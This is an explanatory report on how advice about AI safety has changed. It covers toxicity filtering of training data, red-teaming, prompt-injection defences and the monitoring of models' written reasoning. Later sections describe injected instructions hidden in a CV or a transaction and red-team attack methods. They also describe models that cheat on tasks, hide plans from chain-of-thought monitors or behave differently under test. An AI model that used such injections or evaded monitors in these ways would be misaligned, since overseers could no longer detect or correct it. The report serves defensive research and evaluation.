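Automatic scores have a similar bias. Jigsaw's own early tests showed that Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that it also overrates the toxicity of African American English and reclaimed slurs. They cite a 2021 study led by Albert Xu as finding that filtering disproportionately removes such text, and they argue that this makes models worse at understanding the communities concerned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites studies on cultural bias in filters and damage to the quality of the remaining data, including a 2021 study led by Johannes Welbl.

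More precise filtering may avoid some of this harm. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed individual toxic or hateful sentences, 3.39% of the total, from the training data of small models. The models became significantly less biased and performed slightly worse. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences instead hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the smaller dataset alone does not explain the reduction in bias.

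### A model that has never seen an insult

In 2023 a team led by Shayne Longpre found that filtering also made models worse at identifying toxic text and at most kinds of question answering, according to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Weaker toxicity detection matters more for a model that moderates comments, which has to recognise insults, than for a chatbot, which mainly has to avoid producing them.

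Li and colleagues suspected that filtering could backfire for chatbots too, because developers nearly always give a model more training or other corrections after pretraining. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 mixed with text from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, with the 4chan share ranging from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic.

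One method was steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. Another was preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The table scores the toxicity of the models' output on two sets of prompts from 0 to 100. The last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better there too.

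| Model | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| C4 only, preference training | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
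| 10% 4chan, preference training | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Before any correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model. After weak steering or preference training, it was less toxic than the C4 model given the same treatment, with almost no increase in prediction loss. Heavier steering gave a less consistent advantage. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model was much less toxic on one set of prompts but no better on the other. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers gave it an advantage of only about two points. The benefit from steering began to shrink when more than 10% of the training data was 4chan text.

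The researchers' explanation is that a model represents a rare concept poorly. A model has to store more concepts than it has independent directions available, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

where v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it coincides with another. If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the direction for something harmless, steering away from one damages the other. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, giving the model more examples of a rare concept reduced that concept's entanglement. The evidence from Olmo is less direct. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity could detect toxicity slightly better,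 on average, in the version trained on 4chan.

Li and colleagues' experiment can't support their claim to give "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. The models were small, and all the added toxic text came from one forum, 4chan. The researchers added these posts to C4 without restoring the medical, legal and dialect pages that the blocklist had removed, so they did not test the effect of simply not filtering. They also tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of prompts against the 4chan model and 46% against the C4 model, a difference of 15 prompts out of 200 that could easily be chance. Their closing advice is more modest. They recommend that developers treat the choice of training data as an empirical question and judge it by the finished model.

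Other experiments support that modest advice. O'Brien and colleagues report that the models trained on filtered text in Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* (2025) were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, makes a better case for filtering. The more unsafe images the researchers included in pretraining, the more unsafe images the models produced, and filtering barely reduced quality. But further training raised the rate of unsafe output in every condition, even though it used only safe images. A developer who measured the effect of filtering right after pretraining would have underestimated the final risk in that study and missed the benefit of toxic data in Li's.

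### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, filtered training data based on the knowledge it contained instead of its tone. They wanted to keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Safeguards added after pretraining are poorly suited to such models because users can remove them with a little extra training.

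The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Its stronger filter was also a blocklist, which dropped documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on risky biology. This removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, slightly more than C4's blocklist had. In the last phase of training, a weaker version sent flagged documents to a classifier, which cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

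Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the target topics, while their scores on unrelated tests stayed about the same as those of unfiltered models. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added later.

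The tests used only quiz questions about harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, who might find it harder to collect good training material. The filtered models could also answer the questions when given a passage that contained the answer, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web and easily find the dangerous information there.

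O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for biology and not for insults because it is effective against precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not against general tendencies such as rudeness. Their reasoning is that a model can be rude using words it picked up anywhere, but can't recall a laboratory method it has never read about.

Rathi (who works at Anthropic) and Radford (2026) offer some evidence for a related explanation in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, removing only the medical words and phrases rather than whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Dropping whole documents was much less effective,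 giving results similar to those of an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power.

Rathi and Radford then taught the models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical words refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, and did not start refusing ordinary questions. They argue that this is consistent with Li's results. A model only has to tell unfamiliar material from familiar material to refuse medical questions, but recognising an insult requires telling a hostile use of a word from an innocent one, and the model needs examples of both to do that.

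However, the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Developers who filter whole documents, as O'Brien's team did, could have the same problem. The team could not have noticed it because they did not train their models as chatbots.

### Which advice now stands

Expert guidance has moved towards removing specific content. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by an international group of researchers, said that harmful pretraining data sometimes improved safety and sometimes worsened it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for work on shared filters for weapons-related content and child sexual abuse material. It says data curation is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model, but that nobody yet understands which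 capabilities it works for. Its main example is the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the 2026 statement and an author of that study, so the two are not independent.

The table gives the recommendation that the evidence best supports for each kind of content.

| Content | Goal | Recommendation | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related technical knowledge | Keep a model ignorant even if someone modifies it | Filter it out, and add other safeguards | Tests used small models and harmless stand-ins |
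| Child sexual abuse material | Keep illegal material out of the dataset and the model's output | Filter it out | The case rests on law and ethics more than on experiments |
| Unsafe images | Reduce unsafe output from image generators | Filter them out, then test again after later training | Few experiments |
| Insults and hateful language | Reduce toxic output from a finished chatbot | Do not rely on filtering; compare finished models trained with and without it | Mostly small models |
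| Any page containing a listed rude word | Clean up a general web dataset | Do not drop the page for that reason alone | Little direct testing of the effect on users |

This evidence does not support adding 4chan to the training data of commercial models as a general rule. Li and colleagues advise against a share as high as 25% and say developers should find the right amount by experiment.

Developers can also rewrite toxic text instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* describes rewriting harmful passages to explain why they are harmful, so that the model still learns the historical or scientific information in them. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports using a Google model to rewrite 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages for the same reason. However, in the experiment on small models, rewriting toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewritten text carried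 the biases of the model that wrote it.

The older advice still circulates. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) calls website blocklists an efficient first safeguard but warns that they may exclude a lot of data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) states that most developers still use simple filters for certain addresses or explicit profanity, but it cites work from 2020, which is weak evidence about practice in 2026. More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that Beam's developers removed "not safe for work" content from their pretraining data and plan to add detection tailored to individual harms.

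### The scorer changes, then closes

Much of the research on toxicity filtering, including Li's results, depends on Perspective. Jigsaw retrained the model behind it from time to time, often without telling users. Retraining was a reasonable way to correct biases and keep up with new slurs, but it meant that the same text could get a different score from one year to the next.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) compares Perspective's 2020 and 2023 ratings of the roughly 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective rated 21,744 of them as toxic in 2020 but only 11,676 in February 2023, a fall of 46% by those counts, although the paper reports 49%. The rule "drop everything that scores above 0.5" would have removed nearly twice as many of these prompts in 2020 as in 2023, so a developer following the same written advice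 in both years could have built quite different datasets.

Comparisons between models changed too. When the researchers rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although neither the model nor its answers had changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that researchers record the date of every score and rescore old text before comparing it with new results. They also wanted Jigsaw to number its versions and announce changes. Jigsaw ran a mailing list for announcements but warned that it could not cover every update.

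Perspective also had a limitation that its published documentation didn't mention. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text. The average C4 document is several times that length, so a developer who submitted whole pages would have filtered them based only on their opening lines.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, as it stood on 25 July 2026, says that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw would accept no new requests for access after February. Jigsaw is deprecating the service without naming an alternative, as the page refers only to "various tools" inspired by Perspective. The page attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool. It does not mention bias or give advice on scores from earlier versions.

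The closure therefore does not withdraw the advice to filter by toxicity score. The criticism of C4's blocklist was not a reversal either, because it came from researchers outside the team that built the dataset. Dodge and colleagues also published a copy of C4 made without the blocklist, which is more useful to developers than a warning alone, but a developer has to know about the problem to choose that copy.

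After December, other researchers will still be able to repeat Li's training runs but not score the results with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets as a fixed reference, and have asked Jigsaw to release its models and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled its training data. Their archive contains only recent scores, so without the older versions of the model, nobody can work out exactly which documents a filter removed in 2020.

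## What happened to early advice on red-teaming and prompt injection?

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it behave harmfully. In 2022 and 2023, companies and governments promoted it as a central safety measure. Critics later objected to vague, one-off exercises, although better advice was already in print. Advice on prompt injection has a similar history. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow instructions its operator did not intend. Some early advice treated it as a problem with a simple technical fix, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned since 2023 that no reliable fix existed.

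### What the crowdworkers found and missed

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to make its models say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful.

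About 50 people made 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template to get through more tasks. Reviewers who reread 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Their agreement with the original workers was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

The workers' testing also had gaps. None of them asked for harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code. Some asked about explosives or drugs, but Anthropic didn't know whether they had the expertise to judge the answers. In informal testing, its own staff found successful kinds of attack that do not appear in the dataset.

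Crowdworkers exposed a weakness in testing models with a fixed set of harmful requests. Using fixed prompts, Anthropic had earlier found that a model became less toxic if it was first given 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. When crowdworkers attacked the models live, the sample conversations made no clear difference. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less hostile than attacks from people who could react to the model's replies.

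Other safeguards did better. Models that Anthropic had trained on people's judgements of harm became harder to attack as they got larger. Models that wrote 16 replies and offered only the least harmful were the hardest to attack at any size, though partly because they gave evasive answers.

Ganguli and colleagues called their red-teaming project an early effort and suggested bringing in specialist organisations rather than relying on crowdworkers alone. They also listed basic questions they could not answer, including who should do the testing and what counts as a successful attack. A company that copied the exercise as a complete safety test would have gone beyond their advice.

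### The British government already advised repeated testing

In October 2023, days before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of practices for companies developing the most capable models. It advises red-teaming and other evaluations during training, before release and at regular intervals afterwards. It specifically recommends testing again after major updates, because they can make earlier results obsolete.

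According to the list, companies should also give outside testers enough time, a version of the model without its safeguards, and the ability to train it further. Testers should be able to examine the whole product, including moderation filters and add-ons, because they can't find flaws in parts they never see.

So this official guidance did not advise one-off testing before release, although that was a common practice. The government described the list as a "potential menu" and required none of it. It also warned that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable, and that the list "will need updating regularly". In May 2026, two and a half years later, the page showed no update and no notice of withdrawal. Readers could not tell whether the government had dropped any of the practices or had stopped reviewing the list.

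### "Security theater"

By January 2024 the larger problem was that people used "red-teaming" for very different activities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 mentioned red-teaming eight times without specifying who should do it or what should happen to the results. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) compared six exercises that companies and others had described publicly.

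| Exercise | Rounds of testing | Examples of harmful output published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with crowdworkers | One | The full dataset |
| DeepMind, Gopher | One | Some |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 and national security | One | None |
| Various models, at the DEF CON hacker conference | One | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Repeated | Some |
| Microsoft, Bing Chat | Repeated | None |

All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to decide against releasing the model. That doesn't prove the releases were mistakes, because developers could add safeguards instead. But developers followed no common standard for reporting their fixes, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether they were adequate. Feffer and colleagues suspected that a company's own staff might never recommend blocking a release, while outside testers who might recommend it often couldn't enforce it.

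The time available also affected what testers found. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, so they concentrated on harms that were easy to produce. Two of the developers reported six or seven months of testing before release but did not disclose what it cost, so an outside group can't easily tell what a serious exercise would require.

The researchers also surveyed 104 papers and found that 69 dealt only with risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with risks they considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. They argued that this balance was wrong. Their argument is weaker than the count makes it seem, because they classed requests for bomb-making instructions as disputed, and a harm can be serious even if people disagree about when to allow discussion of it.

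Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater". They still wanted developers to do it, since in every case it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to miss. They proposed a list of questions for developers to answer:

- **Before testing:** Which version of the model is it, what threat are the testers looking for, and what would count as success?
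- **During testing:** Do the testers have resources like those of a real attacker?
- **After testing:** Who will see the report, who must fix the problems, and how will anyone check the fix?

Answering these questions would make a result easier to retire later, because a reader who knows the model version and the threat can see when a new model has made the result obsolete. But the six cases came from news stories and public reports, and companies may have done more careful work in private. More than a year later, *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming in workplaces, repeated the complaint about missing guidelines and reporting standards.

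### Adaptive testing is older than chatbots

In an adaptive test, testers study a particular safeguard and design attacks to defeat it. Researchers working on adversarial examples were already recommending this before ChatGPT existed. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system fail, such as a photograph altered slightly so that software misidentifies it.

A safeguard that blocks every known attack may fail as soon as someone designs an attack specifically for it. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) illustrates this with a simple cipher. If people hide messages by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, attackers can learn to move the letters back 13. Switching to 14 places defeats the old attack, but the new cipher is no safer, because attackers will move the letters back 14. Carlini and colleagues had found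 that more than half of the defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference were much weaker than their inventors had reported.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, expanded this advice and gave a mathematical definition of what testers should measure:

worst-case error = the average, over inputs x, of the largest L(f(x′), y) for any permitted x′

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer, x′ is an altered version of the input, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. Testers can rarely try every permitted alteration. If they use a fixed list of attacks, they find only the largest error those attacks cause, which may be much smaller than the true maximum. A fixed list can therefore make a system look safer than it is, but never less safe.

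Adding more random tests does little to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, while an attacker who looks for it may find it much sooner. Carlini and colleagues concluded that testing without adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility".

Anthropic's crowdworkers could change tactics during a conversation, but they couldn't study the model's safeguards because they did not know which model they were talking to. Even this limited ability to adapt let them find a weakness that fixed prompts had missed, and Anthropic's staff found more, which fits the 2019 advice.

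Even adaptive tests can mislead if a model behaves differently under test. Feffer and colleagues cite research on models that seem to have the right values when a question comes in one format but not another, such as multiple-choice versus open-ended. A model that could recognise a test would cause a more serious version of this problem, because it might behave well every time the test was repeated. Testers would then need to make tests look like ordinary use, and developers would need to monitor the model after release.

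### A good notice and a neglected living document

Carlini's 2018 page now begins with the notice "THIS ADVICE IS NOW OUT OF DATE" and a link to the 2019 document by name. The old text remains below. According to the notice, the replacement contains strictly more information, so readers can tell that the old advice was incomplete rather than wrong. The notice lacks only a date. The page's last update is listed as December 2018, two months before the replacement came out, so that date can't refer to the notice.

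Carlini and colleagues also used the 2019 document to correct a misuse of earlier work. In a 2017 paper, Carlini and David Wagner had tested defences against an attacker who did not know they were there, but only to show that some defences failed even against such a weak opponent. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they regretted not having made this clear, and discouraged others from citing the paper to justify weak tests. The correction was helpful, but someone who read only the 2017 paper would not have seen it.

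The 2019 document has fared less well than the notice that points to it. Carlini and colleagues intended it to be "a living document", published its source files and invited other researchers to improve it. They expected the fundamentals to last but much of the specific advice to go out of date quickly. Yet its last listed update is from 18 February 2019, and its public list of changes has only two entries, made two days apart, the later of which explains the author order.

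The document's fundamentals have lasted, as it predicted. Some of its details fit chatbots badly because they assume an attacker who can make only small changes to an image, whereas a chatbot's user can type anything. A researcher testing a language model should follow the principle of adaptive testing but look elsewhere for a checklist. The document doesn't explain this, so its "living" label could mislead readers into thinking the checklist has been kept current.

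### Marking off untrusted text

Prompt injection becomes a risk when a model reads text that neither its user nor its developer wrote. For example, an employer might use a model to score job applications. If an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, the model may follow it.

One precaution is to put delimiters, such as quotation marks or tags, around the CV and tell the model to treat everything inside as information. OpenAI suggested this in a course for developers, and at one stage hoped that labelling the source of each piece of text would eventually solve the problem. In May 2023 the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the course was the first time OpenAI had published its own proposed solution, and called that solution "a bad one". Because the model processes delimiters as more text, they may make it more likely to ignore instructions in the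 CV but can't guarantee that it will.

OpenAI then worked on the models themselves. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than text from strangers, and proposed training models to prioritize trusted instructions. OpenAI now trains its models to give its own system messages the highest priority, followed by instructions from the developer, then the user, and finally text from tools such as web searches. A model that finds malicious instructions in a search result should ignore them.

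This is an improvement because the protection no longer depends entirely on how each developer writes a prompt. But training only makes a model tend to follow the ranking, and it can still fail to do so on an unusual input. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever added a notice to the course that delimiters were not enough.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

Many security specialists first met this kind of problem in databases, as SQL injection. Websites send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written website might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a search term can then make the database reveal or change its records.

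SQL injection has a dependable fix, the parameterised query. The website sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value to look up, whatever it contains. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now much rarer.

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. David C had noticed that many people with web security experience assumed the two were alike. In both, a system treats information as instructions. But a database can keep information and instructions apart with parameterised queries, while a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. It has no separate slot for text, such as a CV, that it can only read as information.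 Someone who expects an equivalent of the parameterised query may connect a model to payments or private records and assume that a fix will make it safe.

David C proposed thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. The aim should therefore be to limit how often an attack succeeds and how much damage it can do:

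- When a model reads text from someone, reduce its permissions to what that person would have. An assistant reading a stranger's email should not have access to privileged tools.
- Use ordinary software rules, outside the model, to restrict what the system can do.
- Record its activity and investigate failed attempts to use tools, because attackers often need several tries.
- If the remaining risk is unacceptable, consider not using a language model for the task.

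David C was sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword their attacks endlessly, and of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. But in the same post, David C recommended marking off untrusted text with delimiters as one layer of protection, citing Microsoft research showing that this can make attacks harder.

David C was inconsistent about whether prompt injection can be fixed, writing in one part of the post that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix it properly and in another that the risk can't be mitigated. The first statement is easier to defend, because the failure of every method so far does not prove that none can work. The practical advice is sound either way, since a developer should not give a model dangerous permissions today on the chance that someone invents a fix later.

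### A reversal that did not happen

Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) presented the NCSC's December post as a change of mind. According to the security company, the NCSC had said two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", and had now realised it was worse.

In March 2023, the NCSC's *ChatGPT and large language models*, by David C and Paul J, mentioned only that models were prone to "injection attacks". In August, the NCSC's *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, by David C, contrasted SQL injection, a well-known problem that people generally knew how to solve, with language models, which might require different testing techniques. It warned that prompt injection might be inherent in the technology and that there were "no surefire mitigations", and it advised organisations to design systems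 so that they could accept the worst outcome of anything the model had permission to do.

*Thinking about the security of AI systems*, another NCSC post from the same day, by Martin R, gave similar advice. It said that no failsafe measures existed and suggested putting a system of fixed rules on top of a model to prevent damaging actions. The December 2025 post therefore added detail to the NCSC's earlier advice and did not reverse it.

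The phrase apparently came from Malwarebytes itself. Its business brand, ThreatDown, reported on the August 2023 posts in *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. The headline attributed the comparison to the NCSC, but it appears in the article in the writer's own words. Malwarebytes seems to have relied on that headline two years later. The article is still online without a correction, so other writers could repeat the mistake.

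The NCSC seems to have edited its August post, which describes a bank whose AI assistant reads a fraudulent transaction and sends a customer's money to an attacker. The Record's *UK cyber agency warns of potentially fundamental flaw in AI technology* and the ThreatDown article quote this example in the same words, but the current page words it differently and adds a question from the customer. Two outlets are unlikely to have changed a quotation in the same way. The edit clarifies the example without changing the advice, but the page gives only its original publication date. Neither outlet quotes the NCSC as comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, so there is no sign that the edit removed such a comparison.

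### Which pages needed a notice

In mid-December 2025, the August post had no notice or link to the December post, which does not mention its predecessors. Anyone who found the August post would have got sound but less detailed advice. Since nothing in it needed to be withdrawn, adding a link would have been enough.

NCSC's formal guidance gives more version and review information than its blog does. *AI and cyber security*, its February 2024 guide for managers, has a version number and separate dates for publication and last review. The guide lists all three of the 2023 blog posts as further reading, but those posts show only a publication date.

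A notice would help most on the March 2023 post because of its advice about malware. David C and Paul J wrote that language models were better suited to simple tasks than complex ones, and that the risk of an unskilled attacker using one to write highly capable malware was low. They expected this to change as models improved. Models can now run code and work unaided, so an organisation should not base its security plans on the 2023 estimate. The post's advice to keep sensitive information out of public chatbots is still reasonable.

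### How to use the old advice now

Most of the early methods are still useful if developers don't expect too much of them.

| Method | Still useful for | Not enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by crowdworkers | Finding everyday harms that a small team might overlook | Weapons, code and other subjects that require expertise |
| A fixed set of harmful requests | Comparing versions and checking whether old faults have returned | Showing that a determined attacker will fail |
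| Red-teaming before release | Finding faults while the developer can still delay the launch | Judging the model after an update or after it gains new tools |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | Making prompt injection harder | Protecting a system that can move money or reveal private data |

The belief that delimiters solve prompt injection most needs an explicit correction, because developers may have built products that rely on it. Besides writing better prompts, those developers would need to check what each existing product can do when an attack succeeds and remove any permissions they granted because they trusted the delimiters.

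## Did the advice on rewarding a model's written reasoning reverse?

In May 2023 OpenAI promoted rewarding each correct step of a model's reasoning as a way to make AI both more capable and safer. Two years later, researchers from OpenAI and other laboratories warned that training a model on its written reasoning could make that reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. The two pieces of advice only partly overlap, so the second does not fully reverse the first. The 2023 method is still a good way to check mathematics, but OpenAI's broader claim about safety now needs a correction, and its announcement does not have one.

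### Grading every step

Language models often solve hard problems better when they write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers can give feedback on only the final answer (outcome supervision) or on each step of the reasoning (process supervision).

Suppose a model is asked to find the numerator, x, of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times x. The model correctly writes 5x = 2(3x − 7), but expands this to 5x = 6x − 7 and answers 7 instead of 14. A grader using outcome supervision would mark the answer wrong, and one using process supervision would also identify the expansion as the mistake. Grading each step can also catch a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

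Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI paper behind the announcement, compared the two methods. People labelled about 800,000 steps, from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's work. It estimates the probability p that each step is correct and multiplies the results:

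score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A three-step solution with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 20% scores only 17%, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. A three-step solution with 90% for every step scores 73%.

The researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that their current reward model had rated highly, because each contained a mistake that the reward model had missed. In tests on smaller models, this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

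To test the reward model, the researchers had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and let the reward model pick one. On 500 problems from the MATH dataset that they had kept out of the training data, the chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time. A reward model trained only on final answers did worse and barely beat a majority vote, which takes the most common answer.

The ranking was the same overall on recent American exams, which the models could not have seen in training. On these exams, the reward models chose from 100 solutions per question.

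| Exam | Questions | Process supervision | Outcome supervision | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision still did better, however much data they used. An earlier study led by Jonathan Uesato had found little difference between the methods on primary-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think this was because the study used far fewer labels.

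### A safety claim that the experiment did not test

OpenAI claimed that process supervision had several safety advantages. The method "directly rewards the model for following an aligned chain-of-thought", and it should encourage reasoning that people can follow. Safety measures often make a model perform worse, an effect known as an alignment tax. Process supervision improved performance instead, at least in mathematics, so developers would have a commercial reason to adopt it. Lightman and colleagues went further and called process supervision "inherently safer". They warned that a model rewarded only for outcomes might learn to exploit the reward.

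But Lightman and colleagues never rewarded the model that solved the problems. They trained the reward model on the step labels and used it only to choose among finished solutions. Rewarding the solver would have required reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behaviour to increase its reward. They called this a "natural next step" and deliberately left it out.

OpenAI's announcement opens by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which most readers would take to mean the solver. The solver was not trained this way, so the safety benefits were a prediction about what would happen if it were. OpenAI cautioned that the results might not extend beyond mathematics, but someone training a mathematics model would have seen no reason for doubt.

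### Why researchers wanted to leave the reasoning alone

By 2025 developers were building reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they act or answer. Developers often rewarded these models only for their final results. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) saw this as an opportunity for monitoring, because training that ignores the reasoning does not directly teach a model to keep signs of misbehaviour out of it. Models that cheated on a task often said so in their reasoning, and an automated monitor could flag this and block the result.

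There is also a technical reason to expect useful written reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it writes the next word or part of a word. To go further, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text serves as its working memory. The text may still leave out something important, because some harmful acts may need little reasoning and a model may write down only the harmless part.

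Researchers call reasoning monitorable if it helps an observer predict or detect what a model will do. Korbak and colleagues warned that monitorability was fragile. Citing a 2025 paper led by Bowen Baker of OpenAI, they said that training aimed directly at a model's written reasoning may make that reasoning a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions.

Korbak and colleagues advised developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that companies issue about new models), and consider monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model. They did not advise against process supervision altogether. They thought some forms might make models reason more safely, and that a large improvement in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability.

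They made no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. Users who saw it could report problems, but companies might feel pressure to train the reasoning to look safe if it were shown.

### Can a developer follow both pieces of advice?

Two recommendations conflict if a developer cannot follow both in the same situation. Checking this means comparing what a developer would have to do under each, which systems each covers and how firm each is. A shared name is not enough to show a conflict, because a term such as "process supervision" can refer to quite different practices.

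There is a good case that the advice reversed. In 2023 an OpenAI paper by Lightman and colleagues presented direct rewards for approved reasoning as a safety benefit. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues listed direct supervision of reasoning as a threat to monitorability. Their examples include training a model to "use valid reasoning steps", and they cite the 2023 paper. Bowen Baker helped write both papers, the second as a senior author. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, endorsed the 2025 one.

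Rewarding a model for correct algebra in its written reasoning should help it do algebra properly, but penalising it for writing that it plans to cheat may only teach it to leave the plan out. A developer could use the reward and avoid the penalty.

The systems also differ. In the 2023 experiment, the worked solution was the model's answer, written for someone to check. A reasoning model can also write a worked solution, but it first reasons separately about how to get there. Its developer could reward correct steps in the solution without training on the earlier reasoning directly. This would not fully protect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model to make its answers look good can also affect its reasoning.

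The change also does not meet the strict definition of a reversal, which requires the same body to recommend against what it once recommended. The 2025 paper gives its authors' personal views, not those of OpenAI or their other employers, and it recommends that developers weigh a risk, not that they stop rewarding written reasoning.

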